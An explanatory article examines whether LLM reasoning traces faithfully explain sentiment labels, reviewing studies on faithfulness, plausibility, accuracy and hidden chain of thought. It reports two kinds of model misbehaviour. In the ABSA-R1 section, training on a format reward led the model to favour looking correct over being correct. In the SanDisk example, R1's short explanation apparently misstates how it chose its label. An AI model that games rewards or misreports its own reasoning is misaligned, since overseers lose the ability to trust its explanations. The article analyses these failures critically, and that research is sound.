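# Reasoning traces as explanations of LLM sentiment labels, and what they cost in compute

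## What is a reasoning trace, and what would it mean for one to explain a label?

Sentiment classification is the task of labelling a piece of text by the attitude or feeling it expresses. Companies use it on product reviews and survey answers, and researchers have long used it as a standard test of language technology. A large language model can do the task without special training. Someone pastes in a review, asks whether it is positive or negative, and gets one word back. The model can also write several sentences or pages of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it gives that word. The trace looks like an account of how the model reached its label, so people are tempted to read it as an explanation. Writing it also takes more computation, because the model has to run again for every word it adds.

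### The labels, and who decides them

The simplest label set has two classes, positive and negative. SST-2, a widely used collection of sentences from film reviews, uses these two classes, and the related SST-5 uses five, from very negative to very positive. GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that Google researchers released in 2020, has labels for 27 emotions plus a neutral option.

An invented review reads, "The screen is superb, but the battery died within a week." If the only classes are positive and negative, most people would probably pick negative, though neither really fits a mixed review. With five classes, both "negative" and "neutral" are defensible. With the 27 emotions in GoEmotions, admiration and disappointment both apply, and the dataset allows more than one label per comment.

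The correct label is whichever one people decided on. Usually paid annotators read the text and the dataset's builders combine their votes, but in many product-review datasets the builders use the reviewer's star rating instead. A trace can give good reasons for "neutral" and still count as wrong because the annotators favored another label.

### How a trace comes to stand in front of a label

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The model takes in all the text so far (the instructions, the review and whatever it has already written) and computes a probability for every token it could write next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so each token can depend only on the tokens before it.

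In direct classification the label comes straight after the prompt. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compare ways of reasoning on five text classification datasets, SST-2 among them, and they write this case as a mapping from a text $x$ to a label $y$, or $x \to y$:

$$y = \underset{\ell \in L}{\arg\max} \; p_\theta(\ell \mid x)$$

Here $L$ is the set of allowed labels, $\ell$ is any one of them, and $\theta$ is the model's fixed parameters. The input $x$ includes the review and the instructions around it. The predicted label is the one to which the model gives the highest probability.

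When the model reasons first, a trace $z$ comes in between, and the mapping becomes $x \to z \to y$:

$$z_i \sim p_\theta(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The model draws each step $z_i$ given the review and the steps so far, then draws the label given the review and the whole trace. Both formulas use the same parameters and differ only in the text that comes before the label. The $\sim$ sign means that the model samples, so a second run on the same review can give a different trace and occasionally a different label. Guo and colleagues ran every configuration five times to allow for this.

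The arrows in $x \to z \to y$ are slightly misleading because they leave out the direct path from the review to the label. When the model writes the label, its input includes the whole review as well as the trace, which is why $x$ appears on the right-hand side of the last formula. The label therefore need not depend on the trace.

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.98 after a trace that is mostly about the battery, and 0.30 after one that is mostly about the screen. The model's label depends on what is in the trace. Suppose another model gives "negative" a probability of 0.97 whatever the trace contains. The content of its trace has no effect on the label, however sensible it reads. Both models fit the formula equally well, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether a trace explains the label.

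There are two common ways to get a trace. One is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking an ordinary model to write out steps before it answers. The other is to use a reasoning model, which writes a long trace first without being asked because its developers trained it to, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well). DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and researchers have proposed its traces as explanations of sentiment labels. Many newer models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the trace on or off.

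Researchers developed most of these methods for mathematics and logic, and Guo and colleagues doubt that they carry over to sentiment. They argue that sentiment depends on context and implied meaning, which don't naturally break down into a chain of steps. Their doubt seems reasonable, because someone multiplying two long numbers on paper needs the partial products to get the answer, but a reader can see that a customer is annoyed about a battery without any intermediate steps.

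### Three replies to one review

Here are three replies that a model might give to the review of the screen and the battery. All three are invented.

| Way of answering | Reply |
|---|---|
| Direct classification | Negative. |
| Label-first explanation | Negative. The battery failed within a week, and that outweighs the praise for the screen. |
| Reasoning trace, then label | The writer praises the screen. After "but" comes the battery, which failed within a week. A device that won't hold power is not much use, so the complaint outweighs the praise. Negative. |

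The two longer replies make the same case in nearly the same words, but one gives the label first and the other gives the reasoning first. In the label-first reply, the model wrote the label before any of the justification, so the justification cannot have produced the label. At best, it is an accurate report after the fact. Because the model writes the justification to follow the label, it would probably have praised the screen if "positive" had come out first. The trace came before the label, so it could have shaped it. This is the mechanical reason to prefer traces as explanations, but it doesn't show that the trace did shape the label.

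### Four things "interpretable" can mean

Someone who calls a label interpretable because it comes with a trace could mean that the trace has any of at least four properties, and a trace can have any one of these while lacking another.

They might mean that the trace is faithful, which means it reflects what produced the label. Suppose the model relies only on the word "died", which turns up mostly in unhappy reviews, and not on weighing the battery against the screen. Then the trace in the table is unfaithful, even though every sentence in it is fair to the review and the label is right. Nobody can check faithfulness just by reading the trace. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) points out that a truly faithful account would have to cover things like every activation value (the numbers computed inside the network), which no reader could make sense of, and that researchers don't agree on a definition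 of faithfulness. It instead uses a proxy that needs only the text, testing whether the reasoning and the answer agree and whether planting contrary reasoning changes what follows. Its seven tasks range from writing code to legal decisions but don't include sentiment.

Or they might mean that the trace is plausible, that is, convincing to a reader. The one in the table is very plausible because it is roughly what a person would say. But plausibility can mislead readers, because they compare the trace with their own reasons for the label and don't know the model's. Hardly anyone would be convinced if the whole trace were "The review contains the word 'died'. Negative." Yet if the model only detects the word "died", that trace is the faithful one.

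A third meaning is that a reader can follow the trace. A two-page trace might reach a negative label, then go over whether "superb" should count for more, whether the label should be neutral, and whether a week is a long time for a battery to last, before returning to negative. Even if every step were faithful, most readers would have lost track of the reasoning by the second page.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had people rate whether they could follow each step of a reasoning trace without confusion, understand the reasoning, and anticipate what came next. These are separate ratings, so a trace can score high on one and low on another. The traces were for questions about how events overlap in time, so applying the results to sentiment requires some care.

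Their questionnaire also has a heading called "faithfulness", under which participants rated whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether it was consistent with the facts in the passage. Readers can judge both by reading the passage and the reasoning, but they can't tell whether the reasoning produced the answer. A high rating under this heading is therefore not evidence of faithfulness in Han and colleagues' sense.

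Finally, "interpretable" might mean that the trace helps a reader do something, such as predict the model's label for another text or catch an error. Suppose a second invented review reads, "My old phone finally died, so I bought this one and I love it." Someone who believed the balanced trace in the table would predict "positive", but the "died" detector returns "negative". The ugly one-line trace would therefore have prepared the reader better for this prediction than the plausible, easy-to-follow one. Clarity ratings can't measure this difference, and Bhambri and colleagues did not ask participants to predict the model's answers or find its mistakes.

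A trace can be useful even if it isn't faithful. Suppose the reply to the first review were "The battery lasted a week on one charge, which is impressive. Positive." The reader would notice the misreading and reject the label, whether or not the misreading caused it. With an eleven-word review, the reader could have caught the mistake by reading the review itself. A trace would help more with long documents, or when someone auditing thousands of labels wants to know which kind of mistake to look for.

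### What users can see in late 2026

All of this assumes that the reader has the trace. Users of several of the leading commercial models don't.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its Claude models, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Anthropic says it withholds the raw reasoning to prevent misuse. Users can get a summary, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. On the Claude 5 models, this summary is hidden unless users request it. Asking a model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply may not work either, since several of Anthropic's models can refuse.

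OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and provides a summary on request. Google outputs only "thought summaries" for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. According to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, Grok 4.7 users can read a summary, but the reasoning itself is returned encrypted, so developers can include it in the next request without being able to read it.

When the reader gets only a summary of the trace, the model still goes from $x$ to $z$ to $y$, but a summarizer then turns $z$ into a shorter text. How plausible or easy to follow that text is depends partly on how well the summarizer writes. The summary is faithful only if it reflects the trace and the trace reflects what produced the label, and the reader cannot check either condition from the summary alone.

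Other providers do return the reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a separate field in each response that holds the chain of thought, and Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models* describes a field with the same name for its Kimi models. Mistral returns a full block of thinking before the answer when the user sets reasoning effort to high.

OpenAI's hosted models do not return the raw trace. Its gpt-oss models have downloadable weights, however, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers who host them can return the raw trace. Bhambri and colleagues note that even gpt-oss is designed for people to see a summary in place of the trace.

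Providers also differ on whether a user can switch the reasoning off.

| Provider and model | Reasoning text the user can read | Can the user turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Summary, on request | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Summary, on request | Yes, except at the top two effort levels |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Summary, on request | No |
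| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Summary, on request | No |
| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | Summary | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | The trace | Yes |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | The trace | No |
| Mistral, Medium 3.5 | The trace, at high effort | Nearly: "none" keeps thinking minimal and leaves it out of the reply |

The best source on Gemini 4, which Google's own guide does not cover, is *Reasoning*, a documentation page for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool. It lists a setting that disables thinking on Gemini 4 Argon, while users cannot turn thinking off on Google's Pro models.

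With some of the strongest models, a user can no longer require direct classification, $x \to y$ with no reasoning in between. When GPT-6.2 Astra answers only "Negative", it may already have produced reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read. A label-first explanation may also follow hidden reasoning, in which case the label comes first only in the part of the reply that the user sees.

The model may also have done no reasoning at all. Anthropic warns that Claude can skip thinking on a simple request, and UK AISI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models sometimes use no reasoning tokens on prompts they classify as easy. An eleven-word review is a very easy prompt. With OpenAI's models, users can check whether any reasoning took place by looking at the reasoning token count that comes with each response.

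The providers don't seem to think that labelling needs much reasoning. Google's guide lists classification among the easy tasks that don't require thinking. OpenAI lists it as a common use for the effort setting "none", though GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it recommends for most reasoning work, doesn't support that setting.

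## What does the claim that traces explain sentiment labels rest on?

Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, give the fullest defense of the view that a long trace is worth having on a sentiment task because it explains the label. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and in the abstract they credit R1 with "superior explainability via transparent, step-by-step traces". All three models are now old, but the argument applies to any model whose trace users can read.

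One claim is that R1 labels sentiment at least as well as GPT-4o, and the other is that its traces let people see why it chose a label. Huang and Wang measured the first and illustrated the second with three examples.

### The setup

The researchers used three datasets. The first had 1,838 Amazon product reviews in five classes, from Strongly Negative to Strongly Positive, and the second had 1,447 IMDB film reviews in two classes. They held back 30% of each for testing, or about 551 Amazon reviews and 435 film reviews. From the third, GoEmotions, they drew 600 test comments, leaving out any that were neutral or had more than one emotion, so the models had to pick exactly one of 27 emotions.

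These test sets are small, and the Amazon one is lopsided. By Huang and Wang's count, 339 of its reviews are Strongly Positive and only about a dozen are Neutral. A program that always answered "Strongly Positive" would be right about 62% of the time.

Every model got the same instructions to rate the sentiment, add a brief explanation, and return both in separate fields of a structured reply. Huang and Wang also used few-shot prompting, which means putting labelled examples in the prompt. They tried 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 examples ("30-shot" means thirty), drawn at random from the training reviews so that every class appeared. In these examples the sentiment field comes first and the explanation field is blank. That is an odd choice for a study of explanation, because a prompt could contain fifty labels and no explanations.

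GPT-4o gave its label first and then explained it, while R1 wrote a trace, then the label, then a justification. Huang and Wang call this a comparison between R1's built-in reasoning and GPT-4o's "prompted reasoning", but GPT-4o's prompt has no instruction to reason before giving the label. They also had no version of R1 that answered without a trace, so a difference in scores could come from the trace or from any other difference between the two models. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) later added the missing comparison.

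### The scores

The headline result is an F1 of 91.39% on the five-class Amazon reviews. F1 is an accuracy score that balances missed cases against false alarms, and here Huang and Wang average it over the classes in proportion to their size. These are the F1 scores (%) at every number of examples:

| Examples in the prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.31 | 74.32 | 74.75 |
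| 5 | 82.33 | 72.39 | 74.15 |
| 10 | 81.26 | 73.73 | 79.25 |
| 20 | 84.70 | 80.43 | 82.50 |
| 30 | 91.39 | 81.76 | 82.37 |
| 40 | 86.87 | 87.99 | 81.57 |
| 50 | 83.35 | 83.11 | 83.02 |

On the five-class task, R1 scored 82.33% with five examples, peaked at 91.39% with thirty, and fell to 83.35% with fifty. That last score is 48 fewer correct reviews than the peak and practically level with both OpenAI models. A reader of the abstract alone could easily think R1 reached 91.39% with five examples, because the sentence that gives both this score and the binary one ends "with just 5 shots", which applies only to the binary task.

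The spike at thirty examples is hard to interpret. Huang and Wang report one figure per setting, whereas Guo and colleagues ran each of theirs five times, so the spike could depend a good deal on which thirty reviews were in the prompt. Huang and Wang also chose each model's best number of examples by looking at the test results, which inflates every model's best score. R1 did lead in six of the seven rows, though, which is better evidence for it than the spike.

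On the binary film reviews, R1 and GPT-4o tied at 99.31%. With about 435 test reviews, that means three errors each, and GPT-4o-mini made four. R1 reached its best score with five examples and GPT-4o with forty, which is the basis for the abstract's claim of an "eightfold improvement in few-shot efficiency". But a single review changes the score by 0.23 percentage points, so one lucky answer could determine which number of examples gives a model its best score.

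The gap was even smaller on GoEmotions, where R1's accuracy was 45.33% and GPT-4o's was 45.17%, a difference of one comment in 600. R1 was also much slower on all three datasets.

Huang and Wang also tested four smaller R1 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters compared with the full model's 671 billion. DeepSeek made these "distilled" models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's output, and they write traces too. Their best F1 scores on the Amazon reviews ranged from 69.84% to 80.89%, all below GPT-4o-mini's best. With no examples in the prompt, three of the four labeled fewer reviews correctly than the program that always answers "Strongly Positive" would have. Evidently a model can write a trace for every review and still label badly.

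### Two layers of explanation

The argument that traces explain sentiment labels starts from what each model shows its users. GPT-4o gives a short justification, while R1 gives a similar one plus its whole trace, including doubts and self-corrections. Huang and Wang conclude that R1 "reveals the full decision-making process", and they contrast it with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, whose users see only a summary of the reasoning.

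This is a fair description of the text on the screen, but hesitation in the text is doubtful evidence of how the model produced the label, because a model that has learned to write "wait" can write it whether or not the answer is in doubt.

Here is how the two models labelled the three reviews that Huang and Wang print:

| Review | Correct label | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SanDisk replacement | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
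| "Got duped" | Strongly Positive | Positive (one class off) | Negative (three classes off) |
| GoPro card | Strongly Negative | Negative (one class off) | Neutral (two classes off) |

In the first review, a customer's SanDisk product fails and some photographs are lost. The company sends a working replacement, and the customer ends the review by "giving it three stars". The five classes correspond to one to five stars, so those last few words practically give the label, and either model could have got the answer from them alone. Huang and Wang credit GPT-4o with balancing the failure against the good service, and R1 with following the story from a bad experience to its resolution. GPT-4o's explanation never mentions the stars, while R1's short explanation does, after the failure and the replacement.

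R1's trace for this review is about 730 tokens long, and a good part of it compares the review with labelled examples in the prompt. In one example, a defective card was replaced with a working one, and the label was Neutral. In another, the customer got a refund and switched to Samsung, and the label was Strongly Negative. The trace concludes that the new review is more like the first. The short explanation leaves out this comparison and presents Neutral as the result of weighing the good and bad parts of the customer's experience.

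If R1 labeled the review by matching it to an example, its short explanation is misleading, and only someone who read the trace would find out. This is the best evidence in the article for the second layer. Someone could easily test whether R1 used the match by changing the label on the matching example, or deleting the sentence about three stars, and seeing whether R1 still answers Neutral. Huang and Wang report no such test.

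Other parts of the trace are less impressive. The word "wait" appears four times, but R1 favors Neutral throughout, so none of these second thoughts changes its answer. The trace ends with a draft reply with a blank explanation, as in the prompt's examples. R1's actual reply contains a three-sentence explanation, which R1 must have composed after the trace ended, and nothing in the trace shows how.

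In the second review, a customer praises a card's storage size and calls the card great for an action camera. The customer had thought the sale price of $119 was excellent, then found that the card had always cost that much, and wrote "Got duped". GPT-4o labeled the review Positive, with the explanation that the good points outweigh the annoyance about the price. R1 labeled it Negative. Its trace describes "duped" as a strong word and treats the deception as the main issue. The only alternative it mentions is Neutral, although the correct label is Strongly Positive.

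Huang and Wang attribute this to R1's "heightened sensitivity to emotional language", and they cite the same review again as an example of R1 dealing openly with ambiguity that simpler models may overlook. That description is generous, since R1's answer was three classes off. Many people who saw only the text would probably choose Negative or Neutral too. But this makes the trace easier to believe than the correct label, so a reader who judged the label by the trace would make the same mistake as the model.

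In the third review, a GoPro owner says that many people had problems with the memory card once recommended for the camera, that GoPro has since endorsed another, and that only the 64GB version is at fault. R1 labelled the review Neutral because the customer passes on information rather than complaining of a first-hand problem. That argument sounds sensible, but the short explanation already contains all of it, so the reasoning trace adds little except length here.

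R1 mislabelled two of these three examples, which isn't typical, since at its best it labelled about nine in ten of the Amazon reviews correctly. But the misses show that a trace can be just as fluent when the label is wrong. If anything, the messiest of the three traces is the one that ends at the correct label. A reader who didn't know the correct labels would have little reason to trust the first trace more than the others.

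The traces show more than the short explanations, at least in the SanDisk case. Huang and Wang didn't measure whether they are better explanations. They didn't have anyone rate the traces, and they leave "quantitative explainability metrics" for future work. Their *Explainable Sentiment Analysis Dataset* (2025) makes that work easier, since it contains the human labels, the models' predictions and explanations, and text from R1's explanations.

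### How other studies score written reasons

Other researchers have scored the reasons that models write for sentiment or emotion labels, usually by comparing them with reasons that people gave, asking people to rate them, or asking another model to do so.

In *Sentiment Reasoning for Healthcare*, Nguyen, Le-Duc and colleagues (2024) trained models on transcripts of Vietnamese medical conversations to give a sentiment label and a reason for it, then compared each reason with one from human annotators. The models scored about 0.4 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and about 0.8 on BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that the models express much the same thing as people in different words, and they say the reasons help users understand the model's reasoning.

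The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. Two of their models wrote the label before the reason, and the other two learned to produce the label and the reason as separate outputs, so the written reason can't have led to the label in either case. The best model got about a third of the labels wrong, so a fair number of the reasons behind that 0.8 presumably supported the wrong label. The human reasons aren't a firm standard either, because the annotators often disagreed and had to settle on a label and a reason by discussion.

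Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, are more careful about what overlap means, treating it as a measure of plausibility and testing faithfulness separately. They had four models label sentences from film reviews and, where the label was correct, pick out the words that supported it. Agreement with the words people had picked was moderate, with a kappa mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on the English sentences (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Unlike the plausibility test, the faithfulness test changed the model's input. They masked the chosen words and measured how far the model's preference for its answer fell.

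Human ratings are closer to what a user would care about. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages from youth health groups in Nairobi, which mix English, Swahili and local slang. Two annotators scored 480 model explanations 0 or 1 on each of four criteria, and GPT-4 scored them by the same rubric. To pass the "faithfulness" criterion, an explanation must accurately reflect the message and how it informed the label, without invented or unrelated material. Raters can easily spot invented material by checking the message, but they can't see how the model used the message to choose the label. A pass therefore shows only that the explanation fits the text, as it does under the "faithfulness" heading in Bhambri and colleagues' questionnaire.

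Ochieng and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to be more generous than the annotators, and that Mistral-7B had the lowest-rated explanations of any model even though it tied for the best F1 (0.90) on the messages where annotators agreed. They conclude that accurate prediction doesn't imply understanding. A simpler reading may be that the labels didn't depend much on the explanations. The output format puts the explanation before the label, so Mistral wrote poor explanations and then gave mostly correct labels. That pattern fits the simpler reading, but the ratings alone can't show which reading is right.

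The most favorable figure comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Justification*. They trained a model called ABSA-R1 to reason before labelling the sentiment toward each aspect of a product or restaurant, such as the staff or the decor. Human evaluators judged 47 of 50 sampled traces (94%) to be logically correct and consistent with the text. Zhang and colleagues say that this ensures that the model's performance is "grounded in reliable and interpretable decision-making processes". The ratings show only that the model usually writes sound arguments about reviews. *Exploring Cognitive and Aesthetic Causality for Multimodal Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2025) reports similar kinds of ratings for the factuality, clarity and fluency of reasons written about tweets with images.

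Model judges are cheaper than people, but some approve nearly everything. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether each of 360 generated reasons from 18 datasets was helpful for getting the correct answer. GPT-4o rejected only one, which concerned the sentiment of a comment about unused software, and a human check found that this rejection was a mistake. Such uniform approval can't be used to tell which reasons are better than others.

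Judges can make finer assessments when their task is more specific. *MME-Emotion* (2025), a benchmark for multimodal models, has a judge mark each reasoning step as correct or incorrect and averages the marks. Experts annotated 373 steps for comparison. *Beyond Classification* (2025) covers emotion and sentiment in speech. Its judge receives the transcript, the correct emotion and the passages that the model quoted as evidence, then scores from 0 to 2 how well the quotations support that emotion. Because the correct emotion may not be the one the model chose, a model could earn full marks for quotations that had no influence on its answer.

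Except for the masking test that Brandl and Eberle ran, all of these scores have the same limitation, which is easiest to see by writing down what goes into them:

$$s = f(x, y, z, r)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $y$ the label, $z$ the written reasons and $r$ whatever the scorer compares them with, such as a human-written reason, the correct label or the rater's own judgment. Some scores of this form leave out one or two of these, but none includes information about how the model got from $x$ to $y$. Two models that give the battery review the same trace and label therefore get the same result on every such score, even if only one model's label depends on its trace.

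These are therefore measures of plausibility, including the one that Ochieng and colleagues call faithfulness. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgment but plausibility can't. Replacing the human rater with GPT-4o doesn't remove the dependence on human judgment, because GPT-4o is there to imitate the rater. In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that researchers score systems' explanations of emotions in faces by text overlap or a GPT-based judge, and not by whether they reflect what drives the prediction.

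Plausibility scores are still useful, because a rater will catch a trace that misquotes the review or argues for a different label, and such a trace is no use to most readers. Faithfulness is harder to score. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) note in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that nobody has the true explanation to compare with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, adds that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because asking for an explanation can change the prediction. Huang and Wang therefore had no standard faithfulness metric to add.

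The risk is that developers will train for plausibility and report the result as interpretability. ABSA-R1's training comes close to this. Zhang and colleagues reward each output with

$$R = \lambda R_f + (1 - \lambda) R_a$$

where $R_a$ is for the correct answer and $R_f$ is for format. A trace earns format points by having the right tags in the right order and by using connecting words such as "firstly" and "therefore". Zhang and colleagues say that the reward enforces consistency between the reasoning and the label, but neither term checks whether the reasons support it. The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.2. When they gave format more weight than that, performance fell, and their own diagnosis was that the model had begun to put "looking correct" ahead of "being correct".

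## Does reasoning first make the label more accurate?

People usually want an explanation of a label that the model has already given. A reasoning trace comes before the label, so asking for one can change the label. In *Reasoning or Overthinking*, Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025) give the example of a news sentence about an airline whose passenger traffic had risen by 3.2% while its seat capacity had risen by 12.2%. GPT-4o labelled the sentence positive without reasoning, negative after a short trace and neutral after a long one. Some of this may be chance, since a model that samples can change its answer between runs. Even so, a user who asked for reasoning to learn why GPT-4o had said "positive" would have got an argument for a different label.

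Reasoning that changes the label might still be worthwhile if the new label were more often right, but if it is more often wrong, the user gets more errors along with the explanation. Every annotator had labelled the airline sentence positive, so both traces ended in the wrong label. The argument in them was still sensible, because planes fly emptier if seats increase faster than passengers.

### Financial news

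Vamvourellis and Mehta, of the investment company BlackRock, used the 4,845 sentences of Financial PhraseBank, a standard collection from financial news. Five to eight people who knew about finance had labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative by its likely effect on the share price, and the majority label counts as correct.

The researchers tested two ordinary models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a small reasoning model, o3-mini. They used four prompts, none with labelled examples. One asked for the label alone, two asked for a short or a long trace before the label, and the last asked for the label and then an explanation. These are the F1 scores (%) of the ordinary models, with the three classes counting equally:

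| Annotators who agreed | Sentences | GPT-4o: direct | Short trace | Long trace | GPT-4.1: direct | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 627 | 56.1 | 54.8 | 50.5 | 55.2 | 50.4 | 53.4 |
| 66–74% | 765 | 67.7 | 63.9 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| 75–99% | 1,191 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 2,262 | 89.5 | 84.1 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 79.9 |

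Direct classification scored higher than reasoning first in every row for both models. The short trace lowered scores most on the sentences where all the annotators agreed, by 5.4 points for GPT-4o and 11.4 for GPT-4.1. These scores don't support Vamvourellis and Mehta's suggestion that reasoning might be modestly helpful on ambiguous sentences. Reasoning still lowered scores on those sentences, though generally by less, and the long trace's largest drop for GPT-4o, 5.6 points, came on the sentences with the least agreement. Direct classification also scored highest in all four groups when the researchers split the sentences by reading difficulty.

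Most of GPT-4.1's extra errors came from neutral sentences. About 59% of the sentences are neutral. GPT-4.1 labeled 46% of the sentences neutral when it answered directly and only 33% after a short trace, so the prompt changed the label of at least one sentence in eight. When it reasoned, it caught slightly more of the positive sentences, but it also found good or bad news in sentences that contained neither.

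One such sentence states only that a property company owns and operates offices in Honolulu, San Diego, Los Angeles and Phoenix. GPT-4o labelled it neutral when answering directly. In its long trace, it interpreted the sentence as news that the company was expanding, and labelled it positive. Vamvourellis and Mehta call this kind of error overthinking, meaning that the extra reasoning leads the model to a wrong label when it would otherwise have chosen the right one.

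The prompts probably made this worse. The model had to say whether a headline was good or bad for the company's share price, or answer "UNKNOWN" if it was uncertain. A routine fact about office buildings isn't really uncertain, so "UNKNOWN" doesn't fit it well, and the model is probably even less likely to choose it after writing a paragraph about what the fact could mean for investors. The loss might have been smaller with a "neutral" option.

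Some sentences that seem to need reasoning can be labelled correctly without a written trace. One example reports a smaller loss than the previous quarter's, which is good news expressed in negative words. Two small models trained on financial text labelled it negative, while GPT-4.1 got it right without a trace.

### Does longer reasoning do more harm?

Vamvourellis and Mehta also claim that longer reasoning makes labels worse. They sorted the replies to each prompt into five equal groups by length. With GPT-4.1 and the long-trace prompt, F1 fell from 82.0% in the group with the shortest replies to 49.0% in the group with the longest.

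This doesn't show that the length caused the errors. A difficult sentence can draw out a long trace and a wrong label, just as the sickest patients tend to have both the longest hospital stays and the worst outcomes. There is some evidence of this in the study itself. When GPT-4.1 gave its label before explaining it, F1 still fell from 77.3% for the shortest replies to 69.7% for the longest, although an explanation can't affect a label that the model has already written. The drop was much smaller than the one with long traces, so length might do some harm as well. (GPT-4o's scores went up with length under the same prompt.)

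A fairer test gives the same sentences to the same model with two different prompts. The study includes such a test, and the result goes against the claim. The long-trace prompt beat the short-trace prompt in 10 of 12 comparisons, across three models and four levels of agreement. The researchers could also have checked how well direct classification did on the sentences with the longest traces, but they don't report this.

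The study treats o3-mini's poor scores as further evidence against reasoning, but they could just as easily reflect the model's size or training. o3-mini reasons whether or not the prompt asks for it, and the study has no version of it that doesn't reason. On the airline sentence, it used 721 tokens to return the single word "Neutral", while GPT-4o used 10 to return "Positive".

Guo and colleagues compared methods that write different amounts of reasoning about the same texts, so differences in text difficulty can't explain the results. Averaged over their five datasets, the small model Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 65.8% when it answered directly, 73.9% with step-by-step reasoning, and 78.0% when it wrote several traces and took a majority vote. Tree-of-thought prompting, which explores and scores many branches of reasoning, produced the most text but had an F1 of 69.4%. For GPT-5.2, one long trace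 scored higher than a tree search that used nearly five times as many tokens. These methods differ in more than length, and two of the datasets involve sorting news stories and questions by topic or type, not sentiment. Still, F1 did not consistently rise or fall as the amount of reasoning increased.

### Two, five and 27 classes

In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang make the comparison missing from the o3-mini result. They tested 12 pairs of models on the film reviews (two classes), Amazon reviews (five) and GoEmotions comments (27) from their earlier study. In each pair, one model reasoned before answering and the other did not. They ran all 24 models on each dataset with seven settings for the number of examples in the prompt, for a total of 504 configurations.

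The abstract gives a range from a loss of 19.9 points on two classes to a gain of 16.0 points on 27 classes. These are the largest loss and gain from prompts with no examples, and they come from different kinds of pair.

The 19.9-point loss comes from comparing reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0% on the film reviews, while its base model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 97.9%. With labelled examples in the prompt, both scored 99.3%. R1 needed only five examples to reach that score, and five film reviews can't have taught a model of that size to recognise praise. More likely, they showed it what kind of answer to give. R1 may have been returning labels outside the allowed set, or replies the scoring program couldn't read, but Huang and Wang don't break down the errors.

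That single result also distorts the average. Across the five pairs, the reasoning models lost an average of 5.9 points on film reviews when the prompt had no examples, but 2.4 points if R1 is excluded. More seriously, these pairs don't isolate the effect of writing a trace, because the training that turned V3 into R1 also changed the model in other ways.

The other seven pairs are much cleaner, because each consists of one model with its thinking mode on and off. The models are four sizes of Qwen3, two of IBM's Granite 3.3, and Mistral's Magistral, with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Huang and Wang compared each model's scores with no examples and again at its best number of examples, which gives 14 comparisons per dataset. The average changes here follow from their scores:

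| Dataset | Classes | Thinking helped | Average change, no examples | Average change, best number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 9 of 14 | +0.5 points | −0.3 points |
| Amazon reviews | 5 | 6 of 14 | +0.5 points | −3.0 points |
| GoEmotions | 27 | 12 of 14 | +4.3 points | +3.4 points |

Models clearly did better on the 27 emotions when they thought first. Only the smallest, Granite 2B, did worse. Magistral gained the most, 16.0 points, but this is less impressive because it started from 22.0%, the lowest score of any model answering without thinking or examples. With examples it gained 8.8 points, still the largest gain. In the other set of pairs, the three largest reasoning models also beat their base models on emotions, by 3 to 5 points, when given examples.

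On film reviews, thinking made almost no difference. Several of the nine wins are by only one or two reviews, and one rounds to zero. The Amazon results range from a loss of 10.2 points to a gain of 12.2. Granite 2B did best with no examples on both of these datasets, so the same result appears twice among the 14.

Huang and Wang say that reasoning helps steadily more as the number of classes grows. The thinking-mode results don't fit that pattern, because thinking helped more often with two classes than with five. The pattern appears when they pool all 504 configurations, but in those pooled results the models that didn't reason average 91.5% on film reviews, although every score the study lists for them is at least 94.8%. Some must have failed badly at numbers of examples that the study doesn't list, so the pooled gap may partly measure how often models failed badly.

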